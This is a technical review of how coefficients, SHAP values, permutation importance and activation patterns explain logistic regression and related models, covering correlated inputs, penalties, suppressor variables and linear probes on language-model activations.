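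φ₁ = [b₁x₁ − (r/2)b₁x₂] + (r/2)b₂x₁

where the brackets hold the direct part. In the example with coefficients of 2 and 0, all 1.2 points for input 1 are direct and all 0.8 points for input 2 come through its correlation with input 1. An auditor can see at once that the model does not use input 2. Even so, the direct part is not the marginal value, which is 2 for input 1.

Michiels and colleagues defend the indirect part with the example of a model that predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate alone. They argue that a patient should also hear about obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate. That advice needs causal knowledge, because the conditional version would give the same credit to any other variable equally correlated with heart rate, including one that a high heart rate causes.

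### Causal analyses

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes this criticism precise. With two inputs, the conditional value is the average of the scores from two causal stories. If input 1 affects input 2, input 1 should come first, and the scores in the example are 2 and 0. If input 2 affects input 1, input 2 should come first, and the scores are 0.4 and 1.6. The averages, 1.2 and 0.8, fit neither story, and if a hidden common cause links the inputs, neither order is right. Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional version confuses correlation with causation and that analysts should avoid it, whereas the marginal version's difficulties with sparse data are practical and often fixable. The argument is convincing if the scores are read as effects, but weaker if the goal is only to learn how much an input's value reveals about the prediction, which is a question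 about correlation.

If the causal order is known, an analyst can average over only the orders that place causes before their effects. Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed these asymmetric Shapley values in 2019, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to gene data. For a linear model, the restriction can change conditional values but not marginal ones, because an input's marginal score is the same in every order. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) intervenes on the individual links in a causal diagram of the inputs. Both methods need causal knowledge that the data alone seldom provide.

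Neither version of the Shapley value identifies real-world causes by itself. *FADO* (2026) tested three common SHAP algorithms on simulated data with known causal effects. All three gave substantial scores, between 0.37 and 0.70, to an input that leaked information about the outcome but had no effect on it. The algorithms agreed closely, but this is little evidence about whether the choice of version matters. Two of them are marginal, and the third is a method for trees that, according to Frye and colleagues, roughly follows the marginal values.

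*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values is often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis, and that researchers should name the version they used. With a logistic regression, readers can sometimes work out the version from the scores. An exact marginal value is zero for every input whose coefficient is zero, so a nonzero score for such an input on the log-odds scale points to the conditional version or to an error in the calculation.

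## Equally accurate models that weight inputs differently

When inputs are correlated, many sets of coefficients can predict the outcome almost equally well, and the ranking of inputs depends on which set the fitting procedure returns. Post-hoc methods have the same problem. On the log-odds scale, for example, an input's marginal SHAP values change whenever its coefficient does.

### How correlation makes coefficients unstable

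Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to 500 patients, about half of them ill, using two standard normal inputs with true coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. If the inputs are independent, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.1, and the weaker input gets the larger estimate in fewer than one sample in 100. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.95, each standard error is about 0.32. The weaker input then gets the larger estimate in about one sample in four, and a negative estimate in about one in six.

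This happens because the separate effects can be estimated only from patients whose two values differ, and few patients' values differ by much. The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor (VIF), which is 1/u, where u is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs do not explain. A correlation of 0.95 gives a VIF of about 10. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, so it is about 3.2 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. In logistic regression the formula is approximate, because patients with predicted probabilities near one half count for more in the fit.

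The sum of the two coefficients is still estimated precisely, with a standard error of about 0.12, so when one estimate is too high, the other is too low by nearly the same amount. An unlucky sample can therefore produce coefficients of 1.3 and −0.3, which change a typical patient's log-odds by only about 0.2 compared with the true pair.

Some inputs are exact combinations of others. Pulse pressure, for example, is systolic minus diastolic blood pressure. An analyst could add 5 to its coefficient, subtract 5 from the systolic coefficient and add 5 to the diastolic one without changing any prediction. Without a penalty, all such sets of coefficients fit equally well, so any of the three inputs could rank first.

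### How penalties divide the weight

The penalty used in fitting affects which of these sets of coefficients the model ends up with. Take two identical inputs that share a total coefficient of 1. The ridge penalty is smallest when each gets 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The lasso penalty is 1 for any split between two positive coefficients. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, attributes this difference to the shape of the penalty. Strictly convex penalties such as ridge pull the coefficients of similar inputs together. This is called the grouping effect, and the lasso lacks it.

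According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), the lasso's choice of which correlated input to keep is fairly arbitrary and liable to change with small changes in the training data. The elastic net of Zou and Hastie adds a ridge penalty to the lasso and, according to *lassopack* (2019), keeps or drops correlated inputs together. Zou and Hastie also proved a limit on the difference between two inputs' coefficients, which *A Component Lasso* (2013) summarises. The limit tightens as the correlation rises, and identical inputs get equal coefficients.

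In the hospital example, a ridge penalty with λ = 5 shrinks the sum of the two coefficients by about 6% and the difference between them by about two-thirds, so the average estimates are 0.53 and 0.40. But the sampling error of the difference also shrinks by two-thirds, so the weaker input still gets the larger coefficient in about a quarter of samples. Ridge makes the size of each coefficient more stable, and therefore its rank relative to the model's other inputs, but it does not help decide which of the two correlated inputs matters more.

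The lasso does not shrink the difference between the two coefficients while both are positive. With a penalty strong enough to halve their sum, it drops the weaker input in about 44% of samples and the stronger one in about 8%. The input it happens to drop then has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero. All of this assumes that the analyst standardised the inputs first, since their scale affects how much a penalty shrinks their coefficients. The grouping effect also explains why the elastic net's marginal SHAP values recovered more of the relevant genes than the lasso's in Chen and colleagues' gene experiment.

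### Why one ranking cannot match every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, because of this instability, a ranking of inputs can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. Suppose two equally good models rank correlated inputs A and B in opposite orders. A faithful ranking that orders the pair must put A above B for one model and B above A for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete.

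They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, the SHAP rankings changed when they retrained the model with a different random seed. For the lasso, they calculated that the ratio of the chosen input's importance to the dropped input's is infinite whenever the two inputs are positively correlated, which makes it the most extreme of the model types they analysed.

Training an unpenalised logistic regression involves no such randomness. Unless some inputs are exact combinations of others, the same data always give the same coefficients, so its ranking of inputs changes only when the data change. The proof still applies to models fitted to different samples.

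Whether explanations should be stable across retrainings depends on who needs them. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio alternate as the top factor across 20 retrainings, and conclude that a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit depend on chance. But retraining changes the model, and an applicant needs to know about the one that made the decision. The ranking is faithful and complete for that model. The instability is an obstacle for someone trying to learn which factor predicts default. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two inputs cannot be separated.

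### Explaining a set of good models

Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews methods that find all the near-optimal models of one type, called the Rashomon set, and report the range or distribution of each input's importance across them.

In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) introduced ShapleyVIC, which measures variable importance across many logistic regression models with close to the lowest loss. They fitted the best model, then drew random coefficients around its own, using a widened version of the estimates' covariance matrix. They kept draws whose loss was at most 5% above the best model's and sampled 350 of them. For each model, they computed SAGE values on held-out data. SAGE values are Shapley values that divide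 up the reduction in the model's loss instead of the prediction for one person. They then pooled the 350 results the way a meta-analysis pools studies.

One of their two examples predicts death among 20,000 intensive-care patients from 21 variables, 11 of which have a VIF above 2. Six of the top seven variables by the best model's mean absolute SHAP were also in the top seven across the 350 models, but the lower ranks differed more. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, ranked 14th by SHAP and 13th on average across the models. It was in the top seven in 19 of the models, and in those haemoglobin and haematocrit, two closely related measures of red blood cells, ranked lower. A hospital that wanted its model to rely on creatinine could choose one of these 19 with little loss of accuracy.

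Ning and colleagues take the absolute value of SAGE for variables with a VIF above 2, because they suspect that large negative values are artefacts of correlation. They describe this step as pragmatic, but it is a weak point of the method. A negative value can also mean that an input makes predictions on new data worse, and taking the absolute value would make that input look important.

The other is the width of the set. In their example on reoffending by 7,214 criminal defendants, race was the second most important of six yes-or-no inputs by SHAP in the best model, but its average importance across the 350 models was close to zero, and they conclude that its importance in the best model was probably random noise. A 5% tolerance makes this result hard to avoid. By their published counts, using race as the only input lowers the log-loss from 0.692 to 0.682, or 1.5%. If the loss is log-loss,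 the set almost certainly includes models that ignore race, and even some with the wrong sign for it. Ning and colleagues also observe that draws from the original covariance matrix would probably all stay close to the best loss, so the 5% set is far wider than sampling error alone would justify. The result shows that a model without race could predict nearly as well, but it is weak evidence that the link between race and reoffending in these data is noise.

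*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) uses a simpler score for a set of logistic regressions that each use only a few inputs. It removes one input's contribution from each saved model, keeps the other coefficients fixed and records the rise in log-loss. In one test, input 599 appeared in the saved models in place of input 600 with a similar score, so the two correlated inputs were nearly interchangeable. Counting how many models use each input would have missed this, because an input that appears in only some of them may be important but replaceable.

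### Choosing a penalty for the sake of the explanation

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, instead chose one model from the near-optimal set. They used 20 inputs to predict whether 1,961 middle-aged and older Mexicans had slow gait, weak grip or poor balance. Several inputs overlapped heavily, including weight, height and body mass index (BMI), which is a function of the other two, and four blood pressure measures, two of which are exact combinations of the other two.

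A ridge-penalised logistic regression did as well as any of the eight other kinds of model they tried, with an AUC of 0.751. Its log-loss barely changed as they varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude. Weakly penalised fits tended to give correlated inputs large, offsetting coefficients, so for the explanation they used the strongest penalty whose log-loss was within one standard error of the lowest. This model had an AUC of 0.749. They calculated exact SHAP values from the coefficient formula, which removed sampling error from the explanation method.

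They also refitted the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original data, and recorded how each input's rank varied:

| Input | Rank by mean absolute SHAP | 95% interval of the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1–1 |
| Sex | 2 | 2–7 |
| Height | 3 | 2–6 |
| C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) | 6 | 2–9 |
| BMI | 12 | 8–20 |

The intervals are more informative than the other check, in which the rankings from 50 cross-validation models agreed closely (Kendall's W of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Any two of those models shared about nine-tenths of their training rows, so their rankings were bound to be similar.

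BMI can rank low even if body size is important, because ridge divides the credit among weight, height, waist measurements and BMI. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues therefore added up SHAP values within groups of related inputs, so that the total does not depend on how credit is divided inside the group. But credit can also move between groups. The group of two interaction terms, such as BMI multiplied by age, scored 0.195, more than blood tests or blood pressure, yet adding it left the AUC at 0.751. Much of its score is probably credit that would otherwise go to age and body size. Comparing models with and without a group avoids this problem. Age and sex alone reached an AUC of 0.734, body measurements added 0.016, and the other groups added almost nothing.

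The strong penalty suits a researcher who wants to know which kinds of measurement predict poor physical function. It is less suitable for explaining one person's score if a less penalised model produced that score, because the explanation would then describe a different model.

### Comparing coefficients with another model's SHAP values

Medical papers often fit a logistic regression and a tree-based model to the same data, then compare the regression's coefficients with the tree-based model's SHAP values. This changes the model and the explanation method at the same time, so a difference between the rankings could come from either.

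In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*, Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) studied 861 patients who had thyroid surgery at a Spanish hospital. They trained the models on the 432 patients seen before 2019, 94 of whom had cancer, and tested them on the 429 seen later. Twelve clinical predictors gave 14 model terms. The unpenalized logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.838, against 0.843 for a random forest and 0.844 for XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.

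They computed SHAP values for all three models, including the logistic regression, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

| Rankings compared | What differs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficients and SHAP on the logistic regression | method | 0.85 |
| SHAP on the logistic regression and SHAP on XGBoost | model | 0.88 |
| Standardised coefficients and SHAP on XGBoost | both | 0.77 |
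| SHAP on the logistic regression and SHAP on the random forest | model | 0.69 |
| Standardised coefficients and SHAP on the random forest | both | 0.71 |

For XGBoost, changing the method alone lowers the agreement about as much as changing the model alone. Reporting only the 0.77 might lead readers to attribute the whole gap to the model. The random forest's ranking differs more than XGBoost's from both logistic regression rankings. This may be partly because common SHAP software computes attributions for a random forest's probability but for XGBoost's log-odds.

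The distributions of the inputs are enough to explain the 0.85. Most of the terms are yes-or-no variables with very different frequencies, and mean absolute SHAP equals the standardised coefficient times a ratio r that depends on frequency. This ratio is 0.98 for a trait that 41% of patients have, such as a nodule that looks dark on ultrasound, and 0.39 for one that 3.9% have, such as a family history of thyroid cancer. The two measures also differ because the SHAP values came from patients in the test period, only one of whom had high levels of the hormone TSH, compared with 17 training patients.

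The model included both age and age squared. With a median age of 50 and half of the patients between 41 and 59, the two terms have a correlation of about 0.98 and a VIF of about 29, unless the analyst subtracts the mean age before squaring. Suppose the log-odds contain −0.1 × age + 0.001 × age². Each term then has a standardised coefficient of about 1.3 in magnitude and a mean absolute SHAP value of about 1.1, but the two contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean absolute value of only 0.17. Ranking the terms separately would put age near the top even if its overall effect were weak. A tree can instead understate the importance of age, because splits on age and age squared are interchangeable and the tree can divide the credit between them. Adding the two SHAP values for each patient before taking absolute values solves both problems.

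The article lists age once, in third place for all three models, and does not include an explanation of how the squared term was treated. Its other figures suggest that this matters. The logistic coefficients and the random forest rank the top six predictors in the same order. With 14 terms, a correlation of 0.71 means that the squared rank differences add up to about 132, all of which would have to come from the other eight terms. The correlation among those eight would be about −0.57, closer to reversed than to matched. Either the two rankings differ strongly in the lower half, or the published list and the correlations treat age differently. Fernández Alba and colleagues call the rankings broadly similar and the comparison descriptive, which is fair for the top six.

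Levy, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, ran a similar comparison on 57,227 hospital stays, 241 of which led to a pressure injury. In their logistic regression, the average SHAP values had a Pearson correlation of 0.914 with the standardised coefficients. The formula for a linear model guarantees a close match whether or not the model is right about pressure injuries, though they present the result as the SHAP values converging on the coefficients.

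Levy and colleagues' three models had similar AUCs, 0.91 for logistic regression and 0.89 for the random forest and XGBoost, but relied on different inputs. Poor nutrition, activity and moisture were important only in the logistic regression, and smoking only in the tree-based models. They preferred the logistic regression because its inputs agreed with earlier studies and their medical expert, which is a sensible reason when the AUCs are too similar to decide between the models. But its accuracy does not show that it is closest to the true model, as they suggest, because models with different weights can predict equally well, especially when trained on fewer than 200 cases.

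### Linear models of text

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) made a similar comparison for text in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, using a linear support vector machine, XGBoost and two neural networks on restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. Like logistic regression, a linear support vector machine gives every word a coefficient. For each text, they took the most important words according to the model's own weights, LIME or SHAP, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index.

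LIME and, to a lesser extent, SHAP tended to make different models look more alike than the models' own weights did. Lai and colleagues suggest that LIME does this because it uses only a model's predictions. If so, LIME's explanations are similar partly because it fits the same simple form to every model. There is a further flaw in the comparison between LIME and the coefficients of the linear model, a support vector machine. That model returned only a label, so they gave LIME the value 0.999 or 0.001 in place of a probability. LIME was therefore explaining a jump between labels, while the coefficients describe a smooth score.

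They also expected two models to share more important words when they predicted the same label. This was generally true for film reviews. For fake hotel reviews, the overlap between the support vector machine and one of the neural networks was no greater when they predicted the same label, whichever method was used.

### The same label with different reasons

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested the same idea by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets. The analysis used only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, 68.3% on average. It included 93,510 comparisons, each measuring Spearman's correlation between two models' SHAP values. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression, and 35.4% of all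 correlations were below 0.5.

In these figures, models that predict the same labels often rank inputs differently. Thackshanaramana concludes that the cause is the hypothesis class, the kind of function a model can represent, and that models with equivalent predictions need not have equivalent explanations. The second conclusion depends on a weak definition of equivalence, under which only the yes-or-no labels must match. For example, two logistic regressions could have log-odds of 5 + 2x₁ + x₂ and 5 + x₁ + 2x₂, where each input is 1 or −1. Both predict yes for everyone but rank the inputs in opposite orders, even though they belong to the same hypothesis class.

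The conclusion reverses under a stricter definition. One of the paper's proofs uses the fact that SHAP values depend only on the prediction function and the distribution of the inputs. A tree-based model and a logistic regression that gave the same probability for every combination of inputs would therefore have identical SHAP values on the same scale. The models in the experiment did not meet that standard. Their average accuracy ranged from 0.79 for logistic regression to 0.83 for XGBoost, and the study did not compare their probabilities.

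The paper also offers a theorem, according to which tree-based models agree more with each other than with linear models whenever the true relationship contains an interaction. The gap is supposed to vanish if the relationship is purely additive. Simple examples contradict both parts:

- **No interaction, but a gap.** Let the true log-odds be 3 + x₁² + 0.5x₂, with independent standard normal inputs. Each input has its own separate effect. A logistic regression gives x₁ a coefficient of about zero, because high and low values raise the risk equally, and ranks x₂ first. A tree-based model with enough data learns the curve and ranks x₁ first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.97 against 0.40 for x₂. Both predict yes for practically everyone.
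- **An interaction, but no gap.** Let the log-odds be 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The interaction changes each SHAP value by only 0.05, which is too little to change the order of the inputs for anyone.

Curved effects, like interactions, can therefore lead logistic regression and tree models to weight inputs differently, though a small interaction may not change the ranking. Adding spline terms would let the logistic regression fit curves, which would remove the difference caused by curved effects without switching to a tree model.

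Thackshanaramana calls a second experiment, which trained pairs of models on identical data from 20 datasets, the paper's central result. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000 on every dataset. But the study's main experiment used default settings, and by default XGBoost uses all the rows and columns for every tree. If the second experiment also used the default settings, changing the seed had no effect and the two XGBoost models were identical. That would also explain the contrast with Caraker and colleagues, who found that rankings often changed with the seed.

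The paper's worked example about a criminal defendant has an arithmetic problem. XGBoost ranks the inputs as prior convictions, age, charge, juvenile offences and sex, while logistic regression ranks them as age, prior convictions, sex, charge and race. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two rankings, but if each ranking's missing input is placed last, the squared rank differences total 12 and the correlation is 0.66. By the paper's threshold of 0.5, the two explanations therefore do not disagree substantially, although the top two inputs change places.

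The census income data show this more clearly. Among 200 people for whom both models predicted the same label, the models' top three inputs differed by at least one in 99.5% of cases. The top inputs tended to be marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex among the main factors would therefore flag only the logistic regression. XGBoost's top inputs are all categories with several values, while the logistic regression's are numbers or yes-or-no inputs. This is the pattern to expect if the study stored each categorical input as a single column of arbitrary numeric codes, because a tree can split such a column anywhere but a logistic regression can only fit a straight line through the codes. Refitting the logistic regression with one-hot columns and adding up the SHAP values for each categorical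 input would show how much of the difference comes from the encoding.

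## Large coefficients on inputs unrelated to the outcome

A suppressor is an input that has no relationship with the outcome by itself, but the best possible model uses it because it cancels noise in another input. Its large coefficient remains however much data there is, whereas the unstable coefficients of correlated inputs stabilize as the sample grows.

Suppose the log-odds of an illness equal a signal z that no test measures directly. Input 1 is z plus noise n, and input 2 is n alone, where z and n are independent standard normal variables. Subtracting input 2 from input 1 recovers z, so a logistic regression fitted to enough patients has coefficients close to +1 and −1. But a doctor who knows only a patient's input 2 learns nothing about the illness, because ill and healthy people have the same distribution of n.

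| Measure | Input 1 (z + n) | Input 2 (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Standardised coefficient | 1.41 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | z + n | −n |
| Conditional Shapley value | (3z + n)/4 | (z − n)/4 |
| Mean absolute marginal value | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute conditional value | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Permutation importance (rise in log-loss) | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Drop-and-refit (rise in log-loss) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
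| Correlation with z | 0.71 | 0 |

Every explanation in the table gives input 2 a substantial score, and only the last row shows that it is unrelated to the signal.

In the conditional version, the expected log-odds with only input 1 known are (z + n)/2, because signal and noise have equal variance and each accounts on average for half of the test result. With only input 2 known, they are 0, so input 2 adds nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds z − (z + n)/2, or (z − n)/2. Averaging the two orders gives input 2, the suppressor, a credit of (z − n)/4, all of which comes from the order in which input 1 is already known.

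Permutation importance depends on the outcomes, but it still gives input 2 a log-loss score of 0.18. Shuffling input 2 stops the noise from cancelling, which raises the variance of the log-odds from 1 to 3. The extra variance produces the entire score through the term that doesn't involve the outcome, while the term that does is zero.

### How high a suppressor can rank

A pure suppressor's raw coefficient can be larger than that of the input it corrects. Standardising prevents this when there are only two normal inputs. For input 2 to be unrelated to the outcome, its covariance with the log-odds must be zero, which forces

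|standardised coefficient of input 2| = |correlation between the inputs| × |standardised coefficient of input 1|

Here the correlation is 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The suppressor can come close to the informative input but never overtake it.

The suppressor, though unrelated to the illness, can rank above an input that is related to it. Suppose the illness also depends on input 3, an independent standard normal variable with a coefficient of 0.5. The suppressor ranks above input 3 by standardised coefficient (1 against 0.5) and by mean absolute marginal SHAP (0.80 against 0.40). Mean absolute conditional SHAP ranks input 3 higher (0.40 against 0.28), but still gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

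Suppressors in real data are usually somewhat related to the outcome, and their coefficients can have the opposite sign from that relationship. If input 2 were 0.2z + n, higher values would go with higher risk. But recovering z would take 1.25 times input 1 minus 1.25 times input 2, so input 2's coefficient would be negative.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call such weights a filter, which combines the recording channels to amplify a signal and suppress everything else. An activation pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A device that lets paralysed patients communicate needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding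 where to cut needs the pattern and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter.

In one of their examples, only the first of two channels differs between two experimental conditions, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using the second channel raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The factor of two depends on the units, though. The second channel varies much less, so the standardised weights are about 1.8 for the first channel and 0.8 for the second.

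Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. For a model with a single output ŝ = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / variance of ŝ

where w is the list of weights and Σₓ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. For a single input, this is the covariance of the input with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, the covariance is 2 − 1 = 1 for input 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for input 2. The filter (1, −1) therefore becomes the pattern (1, 0).

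Pattern entries have units too, so comparing age with a blood marker requires dividing each entry by its input's standard deviation. If the inputs are independent, this gives the same ranking as the standardised coefficients.

They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements each. The data were 10% signal, 60% a distractor (a strong irrelevant component) and 30% other noise. The table gives the correlation between each set of scores and the true pattern.

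| Scores | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge | 0.76 |
| Patterns converted from any of the three | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |

The misleading weights on channels that contained only the distractor were stable from one dataset to the next, and a test would have found them significantly different from zero. The same is true of the coefficient of −1 in the two-input example, which would be more than six standard errors from zero with 500 patients. That result would be correct, because input 2 adds information once input 1 is known. But the test does not show whether input 2 is related to the illness by itself.

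Penalties only partly help. In a linear regression that predicts z from the two inputs, a ridge penalty λ changes the ratio of the second coefficient to the first from −1 to −1/(1 + λ/N), where N is the number of rows. At λ = N, the coefficients are 0.4 and −0.2. A very strong penalty makes the coefficients almost proportional to the pattern, but the model then stops cancelling the noise and predicts worse.

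The last row of the table points to a weakness of the conversion as an explanation of a model. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that the pattern depends on the coefficients only through the predictions. Two models with different coefficients but identical predictions therefore have the same pattern. For an unpenalised least-squares model, the pattern on the training data is proportional to the covariance of each input with the outcome, which an analyst could calculate without fitting a model. A pattern also gives a nonzero score to an input with a coefficient of zero if that input is correlated with the output, so it is better for locating the signal than for describing the model's formula.

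### Tests on data with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested whether post-hoc methods avoid attributing importance to suppressors. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The signal separating the classes occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and for each dataset they fitted an unpenalised logistic regression to 800 images and held out 200. At the highest signal strength, the models classified almost all images correctly.

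They then scored each method by AUROC (the same as AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Chance is 0.5. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlation did moderately well. Patterns, and a related measure based on the average output at each value of an input, approached a perfect score. Permutation importance scored the upper-right corner, which had only the distractor, higher than the lower-left corner, which had only signal.

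A method's AUROC falls if it ignores signal pixels that the model does not need, so Wilming and colleagues also measured precision among the highest-scoring pixels. The methods ranked in a similar order on both measures.

The benchmark defines a correct score as one that favours pixels related to the class. Patterns estimate that relationship, so they were bound to do well. OpenXAI, which uses the coefficients as the correct answer, would instead have given higher scores to the methods that highlighted the distractor. The results are good evidence that scores from LIME, SHAP and permutation importance do not identify the inputs related to an outcome, even for a simple model with excellent accuracy, but they are not evidence that those methods misdescribe the model.

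*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-input problem with correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, permutation importance, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP value all assign importance to the suppressor. The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains the squares of the inputs, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the suppressor's correct score is also generally nonzero.

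They found the same problem in counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision. In the example, a patient with z = 1 and n = 2 has inputs of 3 and 2 and log-odds of 1. The nearest point with even odds has both inputs at 2.5, so the explanation would recommend raising input 2, which has no effect on the illness.

### What crediting a suppressor can and cannot mean

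Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn these findings into a requirement that a nonzero score for an input should imply that the input is related to the outcome. They call this the "statistical association property". They argue that people assume this property when they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge, find new relationships or choose treatments, but that popular methods lack it. They argue that the problem also applies to linear models, even though these are easy to read, because the same weights can combine independent evidence in one dataset and cancel noise in another.

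They propose starting from what a particular user needs to know, stating it as a formal problem, and only then designing a method. The method would then be analyzed theoretically and tested on data with known answers. This would rule out defining importance as whatever an algorithm such as LIME returns.

One reason to credit the suppressor in an explanation of the model is that the model does use it. If a clerk enters a value for input 2 that is one unit too high, the log-odds fall by one, and if the hospital stops measuring input 2, predictions get worse. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses. But they argue that "uses" is unclear here, because the model's output is z, which is independent of input 2, so patients with high and low values of input 2 get the same predictions on average.

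Both descriptions are true. Changing the entry while holding input 1 fixed changes the output, but a real change in n moves both inputs together and leaves the output unchanged. The coefficient measures only the first effect.

The distinction matters for audits. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the marker is 2 units higher in women, and the log-odds of disease equal the marker plus a constant, minus 2 for women. Women and men have the same risk, but the odds ratio for being female is exp(−2), or 0.14, which looks like strong protection. If an auditor had the coefficient removed because a model should not use sex, the model would overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's.

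A coefficient is therefore not evidence that an input is related to the outcome, let alone that it causes the outcome. A quick check is to compare each coefficient with the input's own correlation with the outcome. A large coefficient on an input with a correlation near zero suggests suppression. This check cannot show causes either, since an input may be correlated with an illness because it is a symptom.

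### Probe directions in language models

The same problem affects research on large language models. These models internally represent each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers often train a logistic regression, called a probe, on these activations to detect whether the model is, for example, processing a false statement. The probe's coefficients form a direction in the space of activations. Researchers may interpret this direction as the model's representation of falsehood, or add it to the activations to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering.

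A common alternative is to subtract the average activations of one class from those of the other. The difference is a pattern, because each input's covariance with a yes-or-no outcome is proportional to the difference between its class means. In the two-input example, the difference of means points along (1, 0), while the probe points along (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

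In recent measurements, the two directions range from nearly identical to very different. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) covers 150 probes on 25 tasks. The median similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the similarity between the patterns and the differences of means was 0.99. The weights also changed more than the patterns when the training data changed. Across five versions of each probe, the least similar pair had a median similarity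 of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

The strength of the penalty may explain some of the difference between such results, since strong ridge penalties pull a probe towards the difference of means. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, fits its probes on standardised activations with a penalty of λ = 10. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines probes without any penalty and argues that they favour directions that fail when researchers intervene on them. In unpenalised linear regression, the weight along each principal component (one of a set of uncorrelated directions in the data) is the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so directions in which the activations barely vary can get very large weights.

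Large weights on inputs unrelated to the outcome can make two probes look more different than they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes weighting the cosine similarity by the covariance of the data, which makes it the correlation between the two probes' scores. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes trained on one kind of truthfulness data worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains this close relationship theoretically and predicts that it can break down when one of the directions is a difference of means. Two probes whose raw directions have a cosine similarity of 0.30 may therefore still classify text similarly.

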